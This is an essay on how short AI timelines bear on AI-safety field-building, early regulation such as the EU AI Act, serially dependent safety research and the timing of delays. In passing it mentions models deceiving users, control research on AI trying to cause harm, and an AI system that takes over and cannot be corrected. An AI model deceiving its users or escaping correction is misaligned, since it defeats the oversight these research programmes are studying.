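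The example leaves out a lot. It assumes that nobody does anything useful until year ten, but real recruits start work before then, so some useful work would get done even if AI arrived in year eight. It also counts a late hour as equal to an early one, although nearsightedness makes the late hour more valuable.

Diminishing returns make it less valuable, and this can change the answer. If the good a field does rises only with the square root of its size, 6.2 times the effort does 2.5 times the good. At a 10% yearly chance of AI, the expected multiple falls from 2.2 to about 0.9. The break-even chance falls from 17% to about 9%. (Cotton-Barratt's models also include growth.)

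The growth rate is also easy to misuse, because it is an average rather than a marginal value. If a field is growing at 20% a year mostly because AI is in the news, one more recruiter might add almost nothing.

### How fast the field has grown

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* puts the historical growth of effective altruism at 10% to 25% a year. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many people who work on AI risk came to it through the movement. The lower part of the range comes from Todd's estimate that membership grew by 10% to 20% a year between 2015 and 2020.

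The upper part comes from growth in donors' commitments, which rose from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021. Of the 2021 total, $16.5 billion was from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Forethought subtracts the FTX money and gets growth of 24% a year. That figure seems to assume five years of growth, but the dates are six years apart, which gives about 20%.

The most recent detailed headcount of AI safety dates from September 2025. Its compiler searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's full-time staff from its website. The estimates came to about 600 people at 68 technical organisations and 500 at 45 organisations that work on policy, governance or advocacy. Based on fitted curves, the number of technical organisations has grown by 24% a year since 2010, and their staff by 21%. Growth among the policy, governance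 and advocacy organisations looked closer to linear, though it sped up around 2023.

The compiler counted about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 three years later. That is growth of 40% a year, but some of the increase probably comes from a more thorough search.

The headcounts in the list are rough. A researcher at one centre reports about 18 technical staff, but the list has 10. Another centre is listed with 25 people, and someone there thinks perhaps a quarter of them do relevant work. The list omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who study safety without calling it that. It also gives an organisation the same size in 2015 as in 2025, which makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow.

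Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone focused on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Published research has grown much faster than the headcount. Another project had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. The model classed 9 papers from 2019 as AI safety (0.3% of that year's total) and 744 from 2025 (6.1%), so the number roughly doubled every year. The share for 2026 was 8.3%, with one of the three conferences still to come. The category has fuzzy boundaries, and a language model decided which papers fell within them, but no plausible change to the boundaries would reduce the growth to 20% a year.

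Training programmes have expanded too. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about three months, has trained 446 fellows in four years. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year and added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice the whole workforce in the 2025 headcount.

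It seems unlikely that the field could employ most people who complete AI safety training programmes, although MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of several programmes, found a similar figure.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* relies on LinkedIn profiles that mention the fellowship and on a subjective judgement of whether each person's current job counts as AI safety work. People who have left the field have less reason to mention the fellowship, so the true figure is probably lower.

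None of these counts shows how much of the growth recruiters caused. The best evidence on that comes from a funder, Coefficient Giving, which in 2023 surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Bergal, who works there, describes the survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The foundation asked respondents to name the four most important influences on their careers, without offering a list. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. In all, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

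Bergal acknowledges that the sample was not representative, that some respondents came through the organisations in question, and that people may have answered with their funder in mind. The survey also left out people who attended a university group and then went into unrelated careers such as banking. It is good evidence that deliberate efforts can change careers, but weak evidence about how many hours of effort each change takes.

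### Projects that take five years or more

In March 2026 Ord argued that people working on transformative AI probably undervalue projects that need at least five years to pay off, such as founding a research field, taking a PhD or rising through a government department. Most of these projects achieve less than quicker ones over three years, but they can achieve far more over a longer period.

Two of Ord's examples come from his own experience. In 2009 he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord credits them with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. When Allan Dafoe first talked to him about "AI governance" ten years ago, Ord didn't know what Dafoe meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field. Both efforts succeeded, and a fair estimate of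 the average return would also have to include those that failed to attract people.

Ord's main calculation is about a book. An author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for it to come out, and then wait another year or more for it to affect anything. Ord allows five years for all this. With a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he thought there wasn't time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

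A project that keeps 80% of its value needs to be only 1.25 times as good as the quick alternative to be worth doing. Under the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord reproduces, a five-year project keeps only about half its value, so it has to be twice as good. This bar is still fairly low, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

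The 80% figure is somewhat generous to the book, because it treats the book as worthless if AI arrives in year four and fully valuable if AI arrives in year six, when readers would have had only a year to act on it. Ord also points out that fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than will later, which raises the value of direct work today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. If it doubles the value of the quick project, the book has to be 2.5 times as valuable before these adjustments to match it.

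### Whether new recruits arrive too late

Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, worried that movement building has much less impact when timelines are short, because programmes take time to plan and run before participants can contribute. Some readers replied that it might already be too late, but four years later it looks like it wasn't. Max Nadeau, for example, went to a small workshop in 2022, which led to a teaching job at a machine learning bootcamp, then an internship in AI safety research, and then a job funding technical safety work.

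The objection is stronger now. Forethought considers outreach to school and university students much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if this happens in 2035 or 2045. In the discussion of Bergal's essay, one commenter guesses that half the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the research ability of the best AI systems, and would already put less effort into introducing complete beginners to it.

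MATS found some support for this when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice when the generated code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept bad code that someone later has to rewrite. Employers expect to look instead for judgement about which research is worth doing, and this usually takes longer to acquire than coding skill.

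The main reply is that training can be quick. One response in the discussion of Bergal's essay says that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. This makes most recruiting look worthwhile even on very short timelines, with outreach to schoolchildren the most likely exception. Another commenter argues that most of the value comes from explaining the situation to people and helping governments and companies coordinate, so it matters less if AI becomes better than the recruits at research.

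The delay varies widely even among successes. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. In 2023, after going through MATS, he founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The book took eight years to have that effect, while MATS took a few months. A recruiter who expects the deadline in 2028 should therefore look for people like Hobbhahn in 2023, who already have most of the skills they need, and leave first-year students to recruiters with longer timelines.

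### Growing too fast

Ord warned in 2014 that a movement might not want to grow as quickly as it can, because fast growth could lower its quality, change its core values or make it more likely to collapse. (He writes that growth might increase "the signal to noise ratio", but he must mean the reverse.) Effective altruism's funding from FTX is an example. By the figures above, FTX supplied more than a third of the money committed in 2021, and that money disappeared the following year.

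A shortage of people to supervise newcomers is limiting the growth of AI safety. In the MATS interviews, organisations said a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of mentoring drops. Many therefore hire only people who need little supervision, even when they have the money to hire more. This is a problem for the compounding model, because recruits who never find a mentor don't go on to mentor others. Extra effort on growth may now do more good by helping mid-career researchers become mentors than by attracting more applicants.

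Some recruits may also make the danger worse by going to work on AI capabilities. One commenter on Bergal's essay argues that early efforts to build the field led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so those efforts have probably done much more harm than good. Others reply that anyone who counts the companies as a harm must also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk as a benefit.

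A recruiter today can mostly set aside that argument about the past, which may never be settled. AI capabilities work already gets so much money and talent that a few more researchers make little difference there, but they make a noticeable difference in safety because the field is small. In the same discussion, a commenter from MATS says that eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one who works on capabilities.

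### Why some research has to come early

A field can't grow through recruitment alone, because recruits need jobs and projects to join. Neel Nanda, who now works on interpretability (studying what goes on inside AI models) at Google DeepMind, had planned to go into finance and considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague". Three internships helped change his mind. He says the research he did in at least two of them had little direct impact, but the internships showed him that AI safety was a real career with real jobs. He then joined Anthropic, where he found the work that suited him.

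Ord's exception for research that gives a field academic credibility covers cases like this one. Research also produces mentors, which the field lacks, because people need to have done research to teach research judgement. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees with Bergal that people undervalue capacity building, but thinks that people who also do object-level work should do much of it. If he is right, a community that postponed all its research for ten years to focus on growth would grow more slowly than one that kept doing research.

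The conference papers offer a rough test of whether early research attracts mainstream scientists. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were connected to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked were, so most of the growth came from outside the original community, as Ord had hoped.

It is less clear that early research caused this. The share of safety papers rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject, and many of the newcomers might have joined the field even without earlier work to build on. Still, they mostly chose problems in areas with an established literature. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability and only nine are about control, the much younger study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

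## Early influence over research agendas, institutions and rules

If newcomers to a field mostly join areas that already have a literature, the people who start those areas strongly influence what the newcomers work on. A researcher who writes the first good papers on a neglected problem may draw far more work to it than she could do herself. She may also draw that work to the wrong problem, and then somebody has to persuade the researchers who followed her to switch to another.

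Finding and correcting such errors is what Ord calls course setting, and he argues that a correction is worth more the sooner it comes. Suppose a community does E hours of work a year, has T years left, and could raise the value of each hour by d if it changed direction. If it changes direction after s years, it gains

E × d × (T − s)

With 12 years left, making the change five years late loses 5/12 of the possible gain, or about 42%.

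A growing field loses less by waiting to correct its direction, because most of its work comes later. If effort grows 20% a year for 12 years, 19% of the total falls in the first five. A community that expects to know much more in five years might accept that loss, since a poorly informed correction can also point people the wrong way.

However, the formula assumes that changing direction takes no effort, but it usually gets harder over time. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training people who could work on several. Each year it delays the change, it has more specialists to retrain and more organisations with a reason to defend the old plan. Going by the 2025 headcount, anyone who wanted to redirect AI safety that year had nearly three times as many people to convince as in 2022.

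Institutions founded early can also persist, though their founders may not control their later direction. Szilárd's campaign created a system for reviewing physics papers, which outlasted the campaign. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit, but it continued to test models.

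The extreme case is lock-in, the point after which a choice about technology, institutions or values is very hard to reverse. Lock-in makes good early choices more valuable and bad ones more harmful, so it is a reason to hurry only for people who have good grounds to think their choice is better than the one others would make.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this difficulty in the 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes and reconstructs the argument. People can prevent a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. In the early years they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly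 and slow".

Collingridge's example is the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see these effects, but cars are much harder to change because so many other technologies have come to depend on them, which Collingridge calls entrenchment.

More research in 1908 would probably not have helped much. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a technology's effects usually become clear only after people have built it into products and spread it through the economy. For example, nobody could measure how a billion people would use chatbots before chatbots existed.

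The dilemma can sound like a choice between acting blind and acting too late, but knowledge and control both change gradually. Suppose that after t years people have a share K(t) = 1 − e^(−at) of the knowledge they need and keep a share C(t) = e^(−bt) of their original control, and that the value of acting is K × C. The best time to act is then

t* = ln(1 + a/b) / a

If the rate of learning (a) and the rate of losing control (b) are both 10% a year, the best time to act is about seven years in, with half the knowledge and half the control. If b is 20% instead, the best time is after four years, with a third of the knowledge. Someone who waits for 95% of the knowledge when both rates are 10% waits 30 years and has 5% of the control left. Nobody knows these rates for AI, and the formula assumes that people get only one chance to act. It still shows why acting on plainly inadequate knowledge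 can be right.

Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict the effects of a new technology, and looked for ways to make late correction easier. He recommended making decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and undo it before it does much damage. He called this corrigibility, using the term for decisions rather than AI systems.

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's proposals for escaping it. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to manage entrenchment, and to prefer many small units of production to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, which a handful of companies train in enormous data centres, looks much like the kind of production he warned against.

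Croy objects that correctable decisions cost more, and that people who can't predict the harm can't tell how much correctability is worth paying for. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Collingridge held that we can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy replies that people build technologies to achieve goals, so flexibility is a waste if it costs more than the mistakes it guards against.

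I think it is fair to say that Croy has the better of this argument, but existential risk is the case where his objection matters least. -

Building an AI system that takes over would be the least correctable decision possible by Collingridge's definition, because nobody could correct it afterwards. Legislators can, however, amend rules about AI. His argument therefore supports great caution about systems that might do irreversible harm, and rules that are easy to revise.

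Croy also thinks that Collingridge was too pessimistic about prediction. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than anyone could forecast those of the motor car in 1908. Where people know very little, Croy recommends trying several approaches and making sure that some are easy to correct.

### Whether influence is cheaper early

The dilemma suggests that a technology is easiest to influence at the start. In Cook and Corlouer's model of AI safety spending, funders can buy influence as well as research. Influence here means control over how AI develops, whether through personal connections or legislation, and it gets more expensive as more groups compete for it and more organisations become able to build AGI. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 90% as much influence in 2017 as in 2015, and 60% as much in 2022, and that it would eventually buy only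 2% as much.

A funder's influence over a company fades, because the company may fall behind or new competitors may make it less important. Cook's central guess is that this influence decays at 25% a year, which gives a half-life of about 2.8 years, far shorter than his figure for research.

A simplified calculation combines the two effects. A dollar spent in 2015 buys one unit of influence, of which e^(−0.25 × 7), or 0.17, is left in 2022. A dollar spent in 2022 buys 0.6 units. Although influence was cheaper in 2015, the early dollar is therefore worth 0.17/0.6, or about 29% as much as the late one for use in 2022.

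The result depends heavily on the decay rate:

| Yearly decay | What it represents | Half-life | Value in 2022 of a dollar spent in 2015, compared with one spent in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | An invented figure for a lasting law or institution | 35 years | 145% |
| 7.3% | Break-even | 9.5 years | 100% |
| 15% | Slow end of Cook's 90% interval | 4.6 years | 58% |
| 25% | Cook's central guess | 2.8 years | 29% |

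Buying influence early is worthwhile only if its price rises faster than the influence decays. By these guesses, the price rose about 7% a year from 2015 to 2022. If it followed a standard S-curve drawn through them, its growth would peak at about 15% a year in the early 2030s, still below the 25% decay rate.

The decay of influence is an argument for maintaining it, not for saving money to buy it at the last moment. In Cook and Corlouer's model, doubling a year's spending on influence produces only 15% more of it. A funder who saves seven equal yearly budgets and spends them all in the final year gets about 1.5 times what one budget would buy. A funder who spends one budget every year ends up with about 3.7 times as much, even after decay. This comparison leaves out the lower prices of the early years and any good the influence does before 2022, both of which would further favor spending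 every year.

OpenAI's board is an example of early influence over an institution. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had also worked at the foundation, joined that year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last once the staff and investors sided with him.

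A law should stay effective for longer, because it also binds companies that overtake the current leaders. But the example shows that formal authority can decay too. It also weakens the case for Ord's 2014 suggestion that people should build lasting capacity early, including political influence, provided that it needs only a little upkeep. Influence that shrinks by 22% a year (a continuous decay rate of 25%) doesn't meet that condition.

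### What early drafting did for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a test of how well an early law holds up. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risks of their use. It would ban some practices, put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, require transparency from others, and leave the rest largely alone. This scheme suits a program sold for screening job applicants much better than it suits a language model that can screen applicants, write software and answer questions about chemistry.

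Lawmakers had begun to correct this before ChatGPT could have influenced them. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, included provisions on general-purpose AI in the position it adopted in December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release.

The larger change began later, in May 2023, when two parliamentary committees proposed duties for companies that provide foundation models, the large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called this perhaps the most significant departure from the earlier drafts. The final law, which entered into force in August 2024, puts duties on providers of general-purpose models and further duties on those whose models could pose a "systemic risk". These provisions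 matter most for existential risk, and the Commission's first draft didn't contain them.

The EU amended the Act in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
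| 2 August 2026 | Most of the other rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, including on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The high-risk rules are late partly because companies lack technical standards that specify how to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. The amendments that delayed the rules took effect on 27 July 2026 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*), six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. They left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

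Starting early gained time. The EU AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law, and its duties on general-purpose models began a year later. If the Commission had started in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and moved at the same speed, those duties would have begun in about March 2027, about 19 months later than they did. That is a long delay for anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The comparison is rough, because lawmakers alarmed by ChatGPT might have moved faster. They might also have written a better law by designing it around general-purpose models from the beginning.

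The early drafters of the EU's AI Act got several things wrong. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lawmakers acknowledge that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. They also found the definition of a "safety component" too unclear for companies to tell whether their systems counted as high-risk. They added a ban on non-consensual sexual images because AI systems that make them had spread since the Act was adopted.

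Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, is more critical, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. If she is right, the 2021 framing has survived amendments meant to fix its problems.

The rules the Commission drafted first will be the last to apply in full, more than seven years after it proposed them. The later rules for general-purpose models took effect sooner, probably in part because they concern a small number of companies and don't have to wait for standards. The Commission has not requested standards for these models. It refers companies to a code of practice instead, although following the code doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

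So the early start was useful mainly because it gave lawmakers a bill they could change once they knew more. This fits Ord's preference for resources that stay useful when plans change. By Collingridge's test, the Act has also been fairly easy to correct. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, and they took effect eight months later. Most postponed or relaxed duties, which is usually easier than imposing new ones, but the new bans passed in the same eight months.

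### Acting before the evidence is in

In the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts describe an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared, or a sudden leap in AI capabilities may make it impossible to reduce the risk.

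This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but late action fails for a different reason. Collingridge worried about technologies that society has come to depend on, whereas a sudden leap in capabilities could be dangerous even if hardly anyone used the system yet, for instance because it was still inside the company that built it. Slow adoption would then give policymakers less time than it seems to.

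There is a good case against making rules too early. Compliance costs can fall hardest on small companies, which is one reason the EU weakened firms' duty to ensure their staff understand AI. A rule aimed at the wrong problem also takes time from people who could be working on the right one, and its failure may discredit later proposals. Some rules require knowledge that nobody has. Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for standards on risks that are much better understood than loss of control, so a detailed alignment standard written today would probably be poor.

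The main argument against waiting for clear evidence of a danger is that the evidence may come too late to legislate. The EU took about 51 months to go from its first proposal to binding duties on general-purpose AI models. If a government started today and took as long, transformative AI would have about a 17% chance of arriving first on Ord's forecast, and about a 45% chance on Kokotajlo's older one.

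Governments can shorten the delay by passing a general law early and leaving the details until later, since amending the AI Act took far less time than creating it. Early rules can also produce the missing evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks. A duty to test models and report incidents is useful even if nothing alarming turns up in the tests, and legislators can easily drop it later.

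Another partial answer is to decide early what to do later, an approach Karnofsky describes in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or government commits now to having certain safeguards in place if a model gains a specified capability, and to delaying the model if the safeguards aren't ready. One such capability is guiding a non-expert through making a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about when such a model will appear can still agree on what to do if it does, and the commitment imposes little burden if it never does.

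It is hard to tell when the condition has been met. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that the model did. This was cautious, but it shows that a capability threshold can leave a lot to the judgement of a company with a product to sell. Under the AI Act's simpler trigger, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Regulators can check that number more easily, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

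These commitments also don't remove the need for early research. A company can promise to have a safeguard ready by the time a model becomes dangerous, but the promise is worth little if nobody has invented the safeguard. A list of triggers doesn't help with a danger its writers didn't think of. And if the commitment is voluntary, the company can rewrite it when it becomes expensive.

### Who will have influence later

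Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expect safety researchers to have less influence over the leading AI projects if advanced AI takes longer to arrive. Many now work at or with the leading companies, so developers are more likely to use their methods and to take unusual concerns seriously. With more time, the field will probably become more crowded. A government might take over the leading project, and officials would probably be harder to reach than company executives are now, even after years of building political connections. If the lead passed to China, these researchers would have even less influence.

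This judgement comes from what Taylor and MacAskill call a rough research note, and the events of 2026 don't clearly support or contradict it. The number of employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* suggests widespread concern inside the companies. But the signatories asked the US government to act, which suggests that many of them don't expect their employers to solve the problem alone. If Taylor and MacAskill are right, people with good access to the companies should use it to establish rules or independent bodies that will still work after that access ends.

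Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model and outlined legislation for frontier AI companies. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also write into law the waiting period he wants before companies use a much stronger model for AI research.

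David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. For example, a leading company might support expensive requirements because it can afford them and its smaller rivals can't.

The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan and weaker for others. Testing and resident evaluators would cost a company like Anthropic little compared with what it spends on computing, but they could burden a smaller company trying to catch up. The waiting period would slow the leaders' own research, because they gain the most from using their newest models in it, but it could still protect their lead if it slowed everyone equally. Amodei's stake in the outcome is a reason to check each provision, but it doesn't show that any would fail to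 reduce risk.

The history of the AI Act partly supports Sacks's concern, since the categories the Commission chose in 2021 still structure the law. If Congress starts from a list written by the head of an AI company, later legislators may spend years adjusting that list without asking what they would have chosen themselves. But the people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and a legislature that refused their advice would have to wait for the knowledge to spread. The legislature could instead take their advice but let an independent body set the tests and thresholds, and require a new vote on the law after a few years.

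## Research that needs a long sequence of steps

A research programme that starts too late may be unable to catch up, because some research consists of steps that people have to finish one after another. Ord calls this serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper, where a hundred crews can't build a hundred storeys at once.

Safety research can have the same structure. To stop models from deceiving their users, researchers first have to catch a model doing it, then work out why it happens, then design a training method that prevents it, and then test whether a method that works on a small model also works on a large one. If each of these four stages takes six months, the project takes two years no matter how many people join it.

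### What extra people can do

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people already doing the work have to take time from it to teach the newcomers. Coordination also gets harder, because ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and twenty form 190.

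Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, sets a limit even when nobody wastes any time. It gives the most that N workers can speed up a job:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the work that people have to do in sequence. Suppose one researcher could finish a programme alone in ten years, and s is 20%. Ten researchers would need about 2.8 years, and no number of researchers could finish in less than two years.

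| Share done in sequence | Time with 10 researchers | Time with 100 researchers | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 20% | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.1 years | 5 years |

The law gives a best case, in which the rest of the work divides perfectly. Suppose instead that each researcher adds a week of coordination to the project. If s is 20%, the fastest team has about 20 people and takes 2.8 years, while a team of 100 takes four years.

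Ten researchers starting the programme now could just finish it if three years were left, but with only 18 months they would be too late whatever their budget. Nobody has measured s for alignment research, and it must vary a lot between projects. Fifty people can run the same deception test on fifty models at once, but only after somebody has worked out what the test should measure.

### How early the sequence has to start

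Ord is less certain about serial depth than about any of the other effects he discusses. He accepts that a community shouldn't save all its research for the final year. But the examples he knew from the business literature spanned a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how the gain from an earlier start compares with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

A couple of years makes a large difference now, though it made little in 2014, when he thought the deadline was decades away. A two-year sequence that starts in December 2026 ends in December 2028, and even Kokotajlo's older forecast implied a 28% chance that AI would arrive by about then.

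People at MIRI have argued for a much longer lead. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that "friendly" AI, meaning AI that is safe and shares human values, would need more mathematics and insight than unfriendly AI. Developers could assemble unfriendly AI from many separate pieces, so more people could work on it at once. He concluded that slower economic growth would be good for safety because it would leave more years for the work that people can't divide.

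Nate Soares applied similar reasoning to individual projects in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Researchers sometimes defend work that advances both capabilities and alignment by saying that it helps alignment more. Soares objects that such work may add alignment research that many people could have done in parallel, while leaving less time for research that must be done in sequence.

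These arguments depend on whether alignment really requires insights that build on one another, and the record is mixed. Learning from human preferences took about five years to get from toy environments to InstructGPT, which is longer than Ord's couple of years. But part of that time went into building good language models, which extra safety researchers would not have sped up. MIRI gave agent foundations a long head start, but that research has so far done little for the systems companies are building. Long sequences are also especially vulnerable to nearsightedness, because a mistake in an early step can undermine all the later work that depends on it.

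Cook and Corlouer varied how serial research is in their spending model and found, surprisingly, that funders should spend faster if research is either highly serial or highly parallel than if it is neither. The parallel case is easier to understand, because early research makes later research cheaper. They left the serial case for later work.

However, they use "serial" to mean that research gets more expensive as it accumulates, because the field is stuck on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Their model sets no minimum time for any step, so we can't use the result to work out how many years before a deadline a sequence of steps has to begin.

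### Whether AI can shorten the steps

Amdahl's law treats the length of each step as fixed, but AI could shorten the steps as well as supply more workers. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and which mathematicians had worked on for decades. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours in total, as many as a person working 2,000 hours a year would work in 440 years.

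This is strong evidence against the idea that a deep problem must take years. But the 88 hours cover only the end of the sequence, since the agents could draw on everything mathematicians had already published about fluids. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

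Mathematics of this kind is also unusually easy to speed up, because a computer can check the proof. The checker can reject an agent's mistake at once, and other agents can safely build on any result that passes. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had also published an exact statement of the problem in 2000.

Conceptual safety research usually lacks both advantages. For example, a computer can check whether a theorem follows from a definition of corrigibility, but not whether an AI system that meets the definition would let people shut it down in a situation nobody had thought of. People have to judge that, and they may not discover a mistake for years. Even if each step has a 95% chance of being right, a sequence of 20 unchecked steps has only a 36% chance of being right throughout. Ten thousand agents could propose far more definitions than ten researchers, but somebody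 would still have to choose between them.

Much safety research is easier to check than the search for the right definitions, so AI should speed it up more. In interpretability, for example, researchers can test an explanation of a model's behaviour by altering the part of the model that supposedly causes it.

Some steps also take time that faster thinking can't save, such as training a large model or persuading a company's board. Suppose such steps take six months of a two-year sequence, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The sequence then takes about eight months, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't get it below six. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, an Anthropic paper cites Amdahl's law when discussing what could slow AI progress.

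The measured speed-up is still far from tenfold. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twofold, and Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. This figure is for AI progress in general, which also brings the deadline closer. Suppose a safety programme and the research leading to transformative AI would each take four more years at the old speed. If AI doubles the speed of both, they still finish together. If it makes the capabilities research twice as fast but the safety programme only 50% faster, the safety programme finishes eight months too late.

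### When a delay is worth the most

Companies and governments can also gain time by delaying AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models when a delay does the most good. He argues that it is just after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how AGI will work. Once it exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects fast progress at first, then slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems.

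Bostrom gives each period a rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. These rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured them. The table shows the rates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and the total reduction they imply:

| Period | Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Cut over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Five years before AGI, slower case | 5% | 23% |
| Five years before AGI, faster case | 10% | 41% |
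| First 3.6 months after AGI exists | 70% | 30% |
| The following year | 25% | 25% |
| The five years after that | 5% or 10% | 23% or 41% |

After this, the risk falls by 2% a year. On these assumptions, the risk falls as much in the first 3.6 months after AGI exists as in seven earlier years in the slower case, or about three and a half in the faster one. Over the first 1.3 years it falls by 48% in total, more than over five earlier years in either case.

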